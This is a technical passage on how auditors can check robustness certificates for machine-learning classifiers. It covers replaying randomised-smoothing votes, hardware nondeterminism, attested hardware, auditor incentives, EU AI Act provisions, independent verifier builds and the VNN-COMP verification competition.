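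After the audit, the auditor can publish the seed so that relying parties can redraw the noise. The service that customers use must keep its noise secret, because an attacker who knows it can search for an input, even within the certified radius, that flips the predictions on most of the few noisy copies the service votes on. Prabhu and colleagues found that the Keras framework uses the same fixed text as its default seed for everyone. Some other software takes the seed from the system clock. Even if the clock counts microseconds, an attacker who knows the starting time to within ten seconds has only about ten million seeds to try. The certificate should therefore require the service to draw its noise from an unpredictable source.

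## Re-running the owner's computation

An unpredictable seed determines which noisy copies the model has to classify, but the owner may still count the votes. It can run the committed model on the correct 100,000 copies of a test point, get 95,000 votes for the winning class and report 99,000. Inspecting the noise won't expose this, because the noise is correct. The auditor has to repeat all or a random part of the computation, or have it run on hardware that the owner can't tamper with.

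The amount of computation required varies enormously. The table is based on 10,000 ImageNet test points with 100,000 votes each, at the speed Cohen and colleagues reported, about 1.1 milliseconds per vote on one graphics card.

| Method | What the auditor needs | Time on one graphics card | What it has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full re-run | the weights | about 13 days | its own hardware and software |
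| Replay of random votes | the weights and a log of every vote | 33 seconds for 30,000 votes | that honest replays agree |
| Attested hardware | no sight of the weights | about two months, if the overhead is fivefold | the hardware vendor |

### Repeating the whole run

An auditor with the weights can ignore the owner's votes and count its own. The owner then has no votes to falsify and doesn't need to run anything for the audit, so the work isn't done twice. No vote depends on another, so the work is easy to split, and 13 graphics cards finish it in a day. Rounding differences between the two parties' machines don't matter, since the auditor isn't trying to reproduce the owner's numbers.

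A full re-run takes a lot of compute when the model is large or the auditor issues many certificates. The auditor could instead draw fewer fresh noisy copies and check whether the vote share roughly matches the owner's. This works for large lies, but small ones take many copies to detect. The auditor needs about 10,000 fresh copies to tell a true share of 97.4% from a reported 97.9%, with a 5% risk of error either way. If it replays the owner's noisy copies and compares vote by vote, 598 copies give a 95% chance of finding a false vote.

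### Replaying a random part

The owner has to record each vote to make a replay possible. The procedure continues once the model, the test points and the noise seed are fixed.

1. The owner runs the model on every noisy copy and writes a log with one entry per copy, giving the test point, the number of the copy and the class.
2. The owner commits to the log by sending the auditor its hash.
3. The auditor picks entries at random, regenerates those copies from the seed, runs the model on them and compares the classes.

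As with the test points, the owner must commit to the log before the auditor picks which entries to check, and the picks need randomness that the owner can't predict. A billion entries take up only one or two gigabytes, so the owner can send the whole log. The auditor should count the votes itself, because the owner could otherwise submit a correct log with a false total. The auditor can regenerate a single copy quickly if the generator can jump straight to any position in its output, as many cryptographic generators can.

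In the example, 4,000 of the 100,000 entries (4%) are false. The false report would have raised the certified radius from 1.62σ to 2.29σ, an overstatement of about 41%. The chance that k random replays miss every false entry is 0.96^k, so 75 replays find at least one with 95% probability, and 150 find one with 99.8% probability. The model calls for 75 replays take less than a tenth of a second.

But an audit covers many points, and an owner could choose to falsify the votes at only a few of them. An auditor who samples from the whole log would then have to check many more votes to find a false one.

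| Points with 4,000 false votes each | False share of the whole log | Replays for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| all 10,000 | 4% | 75 |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 750 |
| 100 | 0.04% | 7,500 |
| 1 | 0.0004% | 750,000 |

Even 750,000 replays take about 14 minutes of model calls. A single false point would also change the certified accuracy by just 0.01 percentage points. An owner could raise it more by adding false votes to points that narrowly fail. With σ = 0.25, a certified radius of 0.5 requires about 97,870 votes. If 200 of the 10,000 points fall short by 500 votes each, the owner can add two percentage points to its certified accuracy with 100,000 false votes. One entry in 10,000 is then false, and finding a false entry with 95% probability takes about 30,000 replays.

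If the certificate lists a radius for each point, the auditor can replay 3,000 votes at every point, which takes about nine hours. At each point, this has a 95% chance of catching an owner who falsified more than 0.1% of the votes. The auditor can allow for smaller falsifications by subtracting 0.001 from the vote share, which lowers a radius of 2.29σ to 2.26σ.

A deterministic verifier produces no votes, and the log has one line per test point. The auditor can re-run the verifier on a random sample of these points. If 5% of the claimed proofs are false, the auditor again needs 59 points, which take at most about 16 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per point. A proof that took 900 seconds on the owner's machine may time out on a slower one, so the auditor should allow more time before calling the claim false.

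### Why honest replays disagree

All of this assumes that the same model gives the same answer to the same noisy copy on both machines. Often it doesn't, because computers round after every step, so the result depends on the order of the steps, which can differ between machines. With rounding to three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101.

A neural network adds up thousands of numbers for each of its intermediate values, and a graphics processor (GPU) divides each sum among many small processors. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the GPU's basic routines (kernels) choose how to divide a sum according to the size of the input. Language-model services group requests into batches whose size depends on how busy the service is, so the order of additions for the same request can change each time, and the small differences in the results accumulate from layer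 to layer. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on an analysis by Thinking Machines Lab, reports that a kernel can give identical results every time for inputs of a fixed shape, and that much of the variation users see comes from the changing batches. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes another cause that is harder to deal with. Some libraries combine partial results in whatever order the processors finish, so results can vary even when the batch doesn't.

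The number format matters too, because formats with fewer digits round more coarsely. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured how much a language model's accuracy varies when only the computing setup changes. On AIME'24, a small set of competition mathematics problems, one 8-billion-weight reasoning model on four GPUs had a standard deviation of 8.39 percentage points with the 16-bit format BF16. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, the standard deviation across the five test sets was at most 1.92 points with BF16 and 0.84 points with FP16, which keeps slightly more digits. Reasoning models write long answers, so one changed word early on can change everything after it.

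Votes in randomised smoothing should be much more stable than that. Each vote comes from a single pass through the network, and rounding can change it only when the two highest scores are nearly equal. Suppose the winning class leads by less than one unit on 1% of the noisy copies, with the leads spread evenly over that range. If the leads computed on two machines differ by 0.0001, which is plausible for 32-bit numbers, about one vote in a million can flip. If they differ by 0.01, as they might with a 16-bit format, about one in 10,000 can.

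An audit can also avoid the biggest cause of variation by fixing the batch size and order, since the owner works through a prepared list of copies. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports exact predictions of language-model outputs computed on four NVIDIA accelerators (L40, L40S, A100 and H100) under fixed conditions. Most of these conditions, such as the hardware, software versions and weights, stay the same during operation, but the batch size varies. If the owner reports the batch size and setup along with the outputs, it can no longer blame a mismatch on noise, and each check either passes or fails. The paper considers rivals who would cheat wherever verification has a gap but comply if they are likely to be caught, which also describes many companies under audit.

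*Stochastic CHAOS* notes that special kernels can make outputs identical regardless of the batch, but they run more slowly. An auditor who replays whole batches doesn't need these kernels and can also find lies more easily. In the example, 5,000 copies really voted against the winning class, and the owner has to relabel 4,000 of them. Because the noise is random, the 5,000 are spread over 250 batches of 400, with about 20 in each. Even by choosing carefully which copies to relabel, the owner can leave only about a quarter of the batches untouched. An auditor who replays three random batches, or 1,200 votes, therefore has about a 98% chance of catching the owner.

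### What an owner can hide inside a tolerance

If the auditor can't get exact agreement, it has to tolerate some mismatches. It can measure how many are normal by running the same job on two of its own machines that differ from each other in the same way as the owner's machine differs from the auditor's. The owner can then falsify about as many votes as the tolerance allows. This table shows what the owner gains when the true vote is close to unanimous.

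| True votes out of 100,000 | Reported votes | True radius | Reported radius | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99,000 | 100,000 | 2.29σ | 3.81σ | 66% |
| 99,900 | 100,000 | 3.00σ | 3.81σ | 27% |
| 99,990 | 100,000 | 3.49σ | 3.81σ | 9% |

A 1% tolerance allows a radius two-thirds too large, and even a much tighter one leaves room for false votes. Suppose one honest vote in 10,000 flips when replayed. The auditor then expects three mismatches among 30,000 replays, and it may accept up to eight so that honest owners almost never fail. An owner who falsifies another one vote in 10,000 will produce six mismatches on average and pass about 85% of the time. That is as many false votes as the owner above needed to add two percentage points to its certified accuracy.

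A better rule uses the scores. For every copy, the owner logs the winning class's lead over the next class, which makes the log perhaps ten times larger. The auditor accepts a replay if the replayed lead differs from the logged one by at most a small amount t, and counts a copy as a vote only if its logged lead is greater than t. If a copy really voted for another class, the claimed class's true lead is zero or negative. An owner who claims this vote has to log a lead above t, so a replay will expose the difference. On the earlier assumptions, with t = 0.01, an honest owner loses about ten votes in 100,000. This lowers the certified radius at a unanimous point from 3.81σ to 3.49σ and makes hardly any difference at a point with 99,000 votes.

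Replays can also show that the owner used a different model to produce the votes. *DiFR* (2025) describes a method for language models that compares each generated token, or word fragment, with the prediction of a trusted copy using the same random seed. The shared seed leaves the provider very little freedom over the output. Within 300 tokens, the method distinguished a model compressed to 4-bit numbers from the original with an AUC above 0.999, where AUC is the probability that a compressed sample looks more suspicious than an honest one. Compression slightly disturbs every output, but a dishonest vote log may have only one false entry in 10,000, so the auditor still needs enough replays to hit one. *DiFR* also describes a method that condenses the network's internal values into short fingerprints. Adding these to the log would make it harder for the owner to fill in votes without running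 the committed model.

Computing with more digits can also reduce honest mismatches. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) cites earlier work that got more stable results by computing in a higher-precision format, even when the weights stayed in a lower-precision format. The service then has to compute in the same format, which the owner fixes along with the model.

### Attested hardware

An owner who refuses to hand over the weights can run the audit in a trusted execution environment. This is a sealed part of a processor that encrypts its memory, so that even the machine's operator can't see or change what happens inside. The chip holds a secret key that nobody can extract, and uses it to sign a statement, called an attestation, identifying the software it has loaded.

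*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) builds an audit on this technology. The sealed environment starts from a public software image, creates an encryption key and attests to both. The owner and the auditor check the attestation. The owner then sends in the encrypted model, and the auditor sends in the encrypted test code and data, so the owner never sees the test data and the auditor never sees the weights. The environment runs the tests and publishes a signed statement that binds the result to hashes of the model, the code and the data. When a customer later sends a query, a second environment checks that it has loaded the same model and signs each answer.

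In a smoothing audit, the test code would derive the noise from the agreed seed, count the votes and compute the radii. The owner could not edit a vote, so the audit would need no log or tolerance.

The prototype ran the eight-billion-weight Llama-3.1 model on ordinary processors in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. It produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a graphics card. Schnabl and colleagues put its cost at 2.2 times that of ordinary processors outside the sealed environment and 21.7 times that of a graphics card, but the second figure leaves out the cost of the sealed environment. By their prices, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the sealed environment and $0.12 on the graphics card, about 48 times as much. They expect an overhead of perhaps five times with graphics cards that support sealed execution, but didn't test this. At a hundredfold slowdown, the ImageNet audit would take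 about three and a half years on one machine.

Limited memory forced them to compress the model to 4-bit numbers, which lowered its accuracy on a standard knowledge test from 58.9% to 51.4%. They suggest that the owner can attest to the compression and then deploy the full model, treating the audit as an approximation. This shortcut doesn't work for robustness certificates, because a radius proved for the compressed model does not apply to the original. Small image classifiers may fit in memory without compression.

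The auditor also has to trust the hardware manufacturer, in this case Amazon. Researchers have broken into sealed environments before, and Schnabl and colleagues cite side channels, active attacks and manipulation of memory addresses. Because each attestation identifies the software image, auditors can stop accepting an image after someone finds a flaw, but this doesn't tell them whether an earlier certificate was sound. If the audit runs on hardware from several vendors, relying parties can choose which vendor to trust, but a flaw in any one vendor's hardware can leak the model and the test data.

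Attestation proves only which code ran, so the auditor still has to check that the code counts votes correctly and that the published image was built from the published source code. Schnabl and colleagues leave denial of service out of their threat model, and an owner who operates the machine could presumably cut the connection before an unfavourable result is published. An abandoned run should count as a failed attempt, like any other withdrawal.

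### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor may have little interest in finding false votes if the owner chooses and pays it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested how much this matters for pollution audits. In Gujarat, India, the most polluting factories had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and risked losing their licence for false reports. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one would have cost around 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind. This suggests that many auditors skipped measurements.

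The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. At about half of them, the researchers made several changes at once. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, and had engineers from independent colleges repeat 20% of the readings without warning, typically ten days later. In the second year, they also paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

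Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant met the standard. For dust from boiler chimneys, the auditors put 7% of plants above the limit, while the repeat measurements put 59% above it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better auditors. But auditors under the new system still placed 39% of dust readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in the repeat measurements.

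The plants in the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this, and the estimate falls to 0.11 when the most extreme readings are capped. The share of plants that met the standard hardly changed, because most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which faced the harshest penalties.

Duflo and colleagues could not determine which change mattered most, because they introduced nearly all of them together. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, so the pay probably helped, but that comparison wasn't randomised. In 2015 the regulator adopted new guidelines that require random assignment, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, an account by J-PAL, the research network to which the four researchers belong.

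They warn that the results may not apply in other sectors, and there may not yet be enough robustness auditors for random assignment to work. But repeat checks should be easier for robustness than for pollution, because a vote with a fixed seed and setup has only one right answer, while a chimney's emissions change between visits. A regulator could have a second auditor replay votes from a random fifth of all certificates. It could also look at prices, since an auditor who claims a full re-run but charges less than the computing time costs probably didn't do one.

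### When an EU certifier may run its own tests

The EU's 2024 AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including robustness. For some of these systems, a notified body, which is an organisation designated by national authorities for this work, must confirm compliance before the product goes on sale. Under point 4.4 of the Act's Annex VII (European Commission, *Annex 7*), the notified body may ask the provider for more evidence or tests. If it is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it "shall itself directly carry out adequate tests, as appropriate".

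The notified body therefore runs its own tests only if it is dissatisfied, and a well-made false vote log might satisfy it. Point 4.4 does not prevent the body from deciding that a vote count nobody has replayed is inadequate evidence. Point 4.3 gives it full access to the training and test data where relevant, but access to the trained model, which it also needs for the replay, is harder to get. Point 4.5 requires a reasoned request for that access and applies only after other reasonable means of checking have proved insufficient. An auditor that wants to replay votes routinely should therefore agree on access to the weights in its contract.

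The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, clarified which systems these powers cover and postponed the dates.

| Type of high-risk system | Can a notified body be involved? | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|---|
| AI in products under the listed product-safety laws, e.g. medical devices | yes, if the product law calls for one | 2 August 2028 |
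| Biometric systems, such as remote identification | yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring or credit scoring | not at present | 2 December 2027 |

For products, points 4.3 to 4.5 now apply as part of the assessment that the product law already requires. If that law lets a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by following harmonised standards, it can still do so if it also applies standards or common specifications covering all the AI requirements. The regulation moved machinery out of this group, so separate rules will cover it.

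The postponement applies to the requirements and the providers' obligations. The Act's article on assessment procedures was not postponed, but a notified body has little to assess until the requirements apply. Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030.

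Providers choose their own notified body in the ordinary Annex VII procedure, as factories in Gujarat chose their auditors under the old system. The regulation makes an exception for high-risk systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises and that need outside assessment, such as a biometric system that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The AI Office is responsible for testing these systems before they go on sale, and the Commission entrusts the work to a notified body, which the provider still pays directly.

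## Building and running the verifier independently

Re-running a sample of test points exposes a false log only if the verifier works correctly. If the owner supplied a doctored build, re-running it will give the auditor the same false result the owner got, that no adversarial example exists. Attested hardware doesn't prevent this, because a chip can attest to a doctored program too. The auditor needs a copy of the verifier that the owner has not altered, and some evidence that this copy gives correct answers.

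### How a supplied verifier can mislead

The software an owner hands over usually includes the verifier's code, the libraries it loads, an external optimisation solver, a settings file, and a script that runs everything and writes the results into a table. The owner can change any of them.

| What the owner changes | Effect | What the auditor can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | the verifier computes some bounds too favourably | the files differ from the public release, and a comparison shows the changed lines |
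| Program file that doesn't match the source | the source looks clean, but the compiled program does something else | the auditor's own build has a different hash or gives different answers |
| Library or solver | the verifier's own files are genuine, but what they load is not | versions or hashes differ from those listed with the release |
| Numerical tolerances | points that narrowly fail now pass | settings differ from the defaults, and answers change when the auditor tightens them |
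| Reporting script | "unknown" becomes "none exists" | the raw log disagrees with the table, and many proofs took exactly the time limit |

For the widened CIFAR-10 network from the 2026 competition, a script that counts timeouts as proofs would raise the reported certified accuracy from 60.28% to 74.61%. The resulting table would show no timeouts, which is suspicious for a network of that size.

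Loosened tolerances are harder to notice. A verifier normally accepts a point if it can prove that the correct class leads every other class by more than zero. Suppose the owner changes this threshold to −0.01 and also divides all the network's scores by 100. A rival class that originally won by 0.9 now wins by only 0.009, so the point passes. The auditor can test for this by multiplying the final scores by 1,000 and running the verifier again. Scaling doesn't change which class scores highest, so the verifier's answers should stay the same, apart from a few close cases where rounding matters.

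An owner could make the altered code act only on its own network, for instance by checking the hash of the network file, so that the build passes every standard test. The auditor can instead test the build with the owner's network, at the claimed radius, on points where an ordinary attack has already found a counterexample. For the CIFAR-10 network, α,β-CROWN must have found counterexamples for roughly 1,076 of the 10,000 points, so there are plenty of such cases. If the build falsely reports "none exists" for 5% of them, testing 59 cases has a 95% chance of catching at least one false report.

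The owner can respond by having the build run a quick attack and report "none exists" whenever the attack fails. The planted cases won't reveal this, because the attack finds the same counterexamples the auditor found. Black-box tests of the owner's build are therefore only a first check, and the auditor should also build its own verifier and run it in place of the owner's.

### Building from public source

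The auditor can download the verifier from the project's own site and build it. The certificate should identify the version by its commit, the hash that identifies one state of the source code. Ladner and colleagues' report on the 2026 competition lists the same NeuralSAT commit as *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Either the code didn't change or nobody updated the entry, and an auditor who relies on the 2026 result would have to find out which. The α,β-CROWN team keeps its competition entry in a separate repository and asks people to use the main version for everything else, so an auditor who follows that advice runs a version that the organisers didn't test.

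Each of the seven top-ranked tools in the 2026 main track needs closed-source software for at least some problems. For most of them, this is the Gurobi solver or MATLAB. For PyRAT, which came third, it is the verifier itself. The highest-ranked fully open tool, n2v, came eighth. The auditor should at least get the closed-source parts directly from their vendors, not from the owner.

### Reproducible builds and the compiler

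If the auditor wants to save time by accepting some results that the owner computed earlier with a different program file, building its own copy of the verifier is not enough. It also has to know that the owner's file came from the public source. The auditor can check this if the build is reproducible, which means that anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets the same file, bit for bit. It then compares the hash of its own file with the hash of the owner's. Ordinary builds often produce different files for harmless reasons, since a compiler may write the time or the folder name into the file. Developers have to remove these differences before a mismatch is evidence of a problem.

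A matching hash doesn't help if both parties used the same corrupted compiler. In his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson showed how to alter a C compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the Unix login program. The altered compiler also recognises the compiler's own source code and puts both changes into the new copy. The attacker can then delete the changes from the source, and each new compiler will still contain them and pass them on to the next.

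David A. Wheeler worked out an answer called diverse double-compiling and described it fully in his 2009 dissertation. It applies to a compiler that has supposedly compiled itself from its own source.

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated second compiler. The result will have different bits, but it should behave as the source prescribes.
2. Use this result to compile the same source again.
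3. Compare the new file with the suspect compiler bit for bit.

If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with, both files come from programs that follow the same source, so they should be identical. A hidden change shows up as a difference unless the second compiler contains the same change. The method needs a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input.

An owner who wants to pass a robustness audit has easier options than corrupting the auditor's compiler. The attack is more realistic when an outsider wants to mislead both the owner and the auditor, as in the earlier example of the tampered random number generator. Most auditors could settle for the easier check of building the compiled parts with two unrelated compilers and comparing the verifier's answers. The two binaries will differ, but any difference in a verdict needs an explanation.

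### Signed provenance

Signed provenance takes much less work than rebuilding. It is a record of a program file's source, the service that built it and the hash of the finished file. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a widely used framework, defines three build levels. Level 1 requires only that the record exists. At level 2, a hosted build service signs it. At level 3, the service also isolates each build and keeps the signing key out of the build's reach, so the developers who start the build can't easily forge the record.

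The auditor can check a signature in seconds, but an owner can get level 3 provenance for its own altered copy of a verifier. The record will then correctly list the owner's repository, so the auditor must check that it lists the public project and the expected commit. The auditor also has to trust the build service. For closed software such as PyRAT, provenance can show that a file came from the vendor, but not what the code does.

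### Fixing the settings

Even an unaltered verifier can give the same answer with stronger or weaker guarantees, depending on how it is run. α,β-CROWN can compute with 32-bit or 64-bit numbers. PyRAT's developers promise protection against rounding errors only on CPUs, but their 2026 competition entry used a machine with a graphics card. NNV includes a statistical method for large networks that gives only a probabilistic guarantee. An auditor who sees "none exists" in a table can't tell which precision, hardware or method produced the answer, so the certificate should include the settings file and its hash.

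The owner shouldn't choose the settings after seeing the test points, because it could then tune them until particular points pass. In the 2024 competition, teams chose their settings before the organisers published the final test sets (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024, *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*). The 2025 competition had the same rule. An auditor can do the same by fixing the settings at the same time as the model. It can safely extend the time limit later, because extra time lets a sound verifier settle more cases but not prove false claims.

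### What the competition can and cannot catch

VNN-COMP's organisers run every tool themselves on rented Amazon machines, so a team cannot edit its results after the run. Each team picks one of three machine types that cost the same, and supplies the settings and the scripts that install and start its tool. But the team also writes the script that reports each answer. Agate's developer attributed its poor result partly to a last-minute bug in the step that writes out counterexamples, which made them invalid.

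On the VNN-COMP website, the organisers ask people who propose benchmarks to generate the test instances from a seed, so that nobody can prepare for particular ones. For example, the aerospace company Collins supplies a script that picks random test points from a dataset and builds properties around them. Other benchmarks hardly change. One based on ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, consists of ten known properties on 45 known networks, and the organisers have reused the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet image benchmarks since 2022. Teams can tune their tools to these over several years, so a good score on them is weaker evidence of how a tool will do on an owner's network.

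For most instances, nobody knows the right answer in advance, so a team that wrongly reports that no counterexample exists loses points only if another tool submits a valid one.

Apart from Agate, the tools in the 2026 main track had a total of 180 wrong answers or missing counterexamples, compared with about 24,100 solved instances. NeuralSAT and nnenum produced 140 of the 180 on a single benchmark, a pair of tiny networks that classify sentences, so tools can give wrong answers even on small networks. The totals combine invalid counterexamples, which only make a model look worse than it is, with false proofs, which can put a wrong statement on a certificate.

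Nobody knows how many false proofs went uncaught, and the scoring gives some reason to worry. Even with the 150-point penalty, guessing that no counterexample exists raises a tool's expected score whenever the chance of being caught in an error is below 1 in 16. That chance may be small on hard instances, where other tools rarely find counterexamples. SobolBox estimates the range of outputs from sampled inputs, and its developer calls its "none exists" answers unsound, but they still earned points on 204 instances. On a benchmark of image generators, SobolBox got credit for nine such answers, one more than any other tool.

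The ACT verifier is a more troubling case. On a benchmark of 200 vision-transformer instances, it reported that no counterexample exists for any of them and received full marks, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 and Vibecheck 111. On another benchmark, the organisers penalised ACT on seven of the eight instances that had counterexamples. This casts doubt on its transformer results, although ACT may handle these networks better than the other verifiers. The transformer benchmark's proposers had removed the instances for which a strong attack found a counterexample, and they warned that it might therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. An owner who reports ACT's result for such a network would be citing a perfect competition score that no one has confirmed.

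Two benchmarks avoid this problem because their designers know the answers. SAT ReLU turns 100 logic puzzles into small networks, half of which have a counterexample by construction. SoundnessBench contains planted counterexamples that standard attacks rarely find. In 2026, SuperSimple gave 14 wrong answers on SAT ReLU, and NeuralSAT gave eight on SoundnessBench, where α,β-CROWN also gave its only wrong answer. Scoring that year still relied on the counterexamples that tools submitted, but the organisers plan to explore using the known answers.

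The organisers have published their evaluation platform, so an auditor can run both benchmarks on its own machine before an audit. The benchmarks' time limits total about 5.3 hours. The auditor can also run a few thousand sampled inputs through the owner's network and check that every intermediate value lies within the bounds that the verifier computed. The ACT tool includes a check like this. One value clearly outside its bounds proves that something is wrong, even if the final answer is correct.

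### A second verifier

An auditor can't rule out bugs by inspecting the verifier. In *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, Komendantskaya (2025) notes that even complete verifiers are prone to bugs and numerical imprecision that attackers can exploit, and that proving a mature verifier correct is close to infeasible because it is so large and complex. Some verifiers can produce proofs that a separate program can check. Where that isn't possible, running a second verifier offers some protection.

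The second tool often can't settle the same cases. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV*, a thesis chapter, finds that the leading verifiers complement each other. In one category of the 2022 competition, for example, nnenum solved many instances that PeregriNN did not, and vice versa. The gap between tools is large for the image classifiers an auditor is likely to see. The table gives the number of properties that four tools proved in 2026.

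| Benchmark (instances) | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware classifiers (150) | 121 | 120 | 118 | 119 |
| CIFAR-100 (200) | 127 | 104 | 88 | 93 |
| TinyImageNet (200) | 139 | 100 | 75 | 80 |
| Networks trained for certification (60) | 27 | 16 | 6 | 0 |

In the last row, PyRAT can confirm at most six of α,β-CROWN's 27 proofs and NNV can confirm none. If the auditor insisted that two tools agree, an honest owner would lose most of its certified accuracy. It seems better to report two figures, one for the points the main verifier proved and one for those a second verifier also proved. The auditor should also run a strong attack on the points only one tool proved, although a failed attack is much weaker evidence than a second proof.

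Agreement between two verifiers is weaker evidence if they share code. Suppose each of two verifiers wrongly reports that no counterexample exists for 1% of the points that have one. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 1 in 10,000 of these points. If half of each verifier's errors come from a shared library, both will be wrong on about 1 in 200.

SuperSimple, for instance, gets its bounds from auto_LiRPA, the library that α,β-CROWN is also built on. Even if the two tools agree, an error in auto_LiRPA may have affected both results. Bright and Vibecheck have their own code but use bounding methods from the same family, so they could expose a programming mistake in α,β-CROWN but perhaps not a flaw in the underlying mathematics. All three of these tools and NeuralSAT can call Gurobi. NNV and n2v come from one research group, and n2v is a rewrite of NNV. PyRAT and CORA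 look like more independent checks on α,β-CROWN because both enclose the possible outputs in zonotopes, a type of many-sided shape, and neither team lists Gurobi as a requirement.

The tools also share inputs. Before VNN-LIB 2.0, each team wrote its own program to read the property files, and the tools accepted slightly different syntax. The new version removes these differences by providing ready-made parsers, but a bug in a shared parser could now cause the same error in several verifiers. All the verifiers also read the same ONNX file, so their agreement isn't evidence that this file matches the model customers use. Their developers could also misread the format in the same way. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that its documentation describes convolution, one of the most common operations in image classifiers, in a single sentence without a formula.

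Commissioning their own verifier may become affordable for auditors. Two researchers built Vibecheck in two months with Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code, and it came second in the 2026 competition with no wrong answers in the main track. However, the model behind Claude Code was probably trained on the public code of existing verifiers, so the verifiers it writes may share some of their mistakes.

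### How aviation qualifies its tools

Aviation has dealt with untrusted tools for decades. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, a developer must qualify a tool that replaces a required step if nobody checks its output by other means. DO-330, a companion standard from 2011, explains how to do this at five levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5.

The level depends on how much harm a faulty tool could do. A code generator can insert an error into the aircraft's software, so for the most critical software it needs TQL-1. A tool that only checks software can at worst miss an error and usually needs TQL-5. It needs TQL-4 if the developer of highly critical software also uses its results to justify skipping other checks. By this logic, a neural network verifier would need TQL-5, or TQL-4 if its proofs replace robustness testing.

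For TQL-5, the developer writes down what the tool has to do in the intended use and then tests it in the environment where it will run. This doesn't require the tool maker's internal documents, so it also works for closed software. The qualification covers one version and one use, and the developer has to reassess it after a change. A robustness auditor could do the same by listing the layer types, network sizes and number formats for which it has tested its verifier, and repeating the tests after each update. But these rules are meant to catch honest mistakes. A build that gives wrong results only on one owner's network would pass, so the auditor has to build the verifier itself as well as qualify it.

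DO-178C assumes that developers write software from requirements, which doesn't fit a trained network well. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, have been working on a joint standard for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324, since 2019. It was still a draft in 2025 after several delays, so an auditor should check its status with either body before citing it as a requirement. The industry is clearly interested in verifiers, though. Collins describes assessing correctness and robustness as a crucial step towards showing that a network has no unintended functions.

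### Honest builds that are still wrong

Even an honest build with sensible settings can prove something that is false for the running model. Suppose a network adds 16,777,216 to 0.9 and later subtracts it. In exact arithmetic the result is 0.9, but in 32-bit arithmetic the sum rounds to 16,777,216 and the result is 0. A verifier that assumes exact arithmetic then proves properties of a network that no customer uses. Some verifiers round their bounds outwards, which protects the proof against their own rounding errors but not against those of the deployed network. *No Soundness in the Real World*, the 2025 paper that found this gap in every verifier its authors knew, also shows that an owner can exploit it. It describes networks that detect the order or precision of additions on the machine where they run and change their behaviour accordingly, which misled every verifier tested. For an ordinary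 network, the auditor can measure how much the scores differ between the verification and deployment machines, and require the correct class to lead by clearly more than that. In the 2026 competition, the organisers allowed for output differences of up to 0.0001. A required lead doesn't stop a network built to exploit rounding, so the auditor should also inspect the weights for extremely large or small values and attack the model in the environment where customers will use it.

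## Proofs that can be checked without trusting the verifier

An auditor who builds a verifier from public source is safe from a doctored copy, but a bug in that source can still put a false statement on the certificate. To prevent this, the verifier can write a proof of its answer to a file that a much smaller program can check. The owner can then run any verifier on its own machines, because if the file passes the check, it doesn't matter whether the verifier was buggy or doctored.

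A counterexample needs no such file, but the claim that none exists covers infinitely many inputs, so running the network on a million of them can't prove it. In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) extended a verifier called Marabou to produce proofs of this claim. At the time, they knew of no other neural-network verifier that could do so.

### How a proof tree works

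For example, a tiny network might have one input x and two neurons. The first neuron computes ReLU(x) and the second ReLU(−x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves all others unchanged. The output y is their sum, which equals |x|. The owner claims that y stays below 1.5 for every x between −1 and 1, and the verifier searches for an x in that range with y ≥ 1.5.

The verifier starts with only the fact that each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1. This range allows their sum to be as large as 2, so it doesn't rule out a counterexample. The verifier therefore splits the problem at x = 0. In each half, both neurons follow a linear equation.

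| | Half with x ≥ 0 | Half with x ≤ 0 |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron, output f₁ | f₁ − x = 0 | f₁ = 0 |
| Second neuron, output f₂ | f₂ = 0 | f₂ + x = 0 |
| Network output y | f₁ + f₂ − y = 0 | f₁ + f₂ − y = 0 |

In the left column, subtracting the first two equations from the third gives x − y = 0. But x is at most 1 and y is at least 1.5, so x − y is at most −0.5. In the right column, the same subtraction gives −x − y = 0, but −x − y is also at most −0.5. The two halves cover every input, so there is no counterexample.

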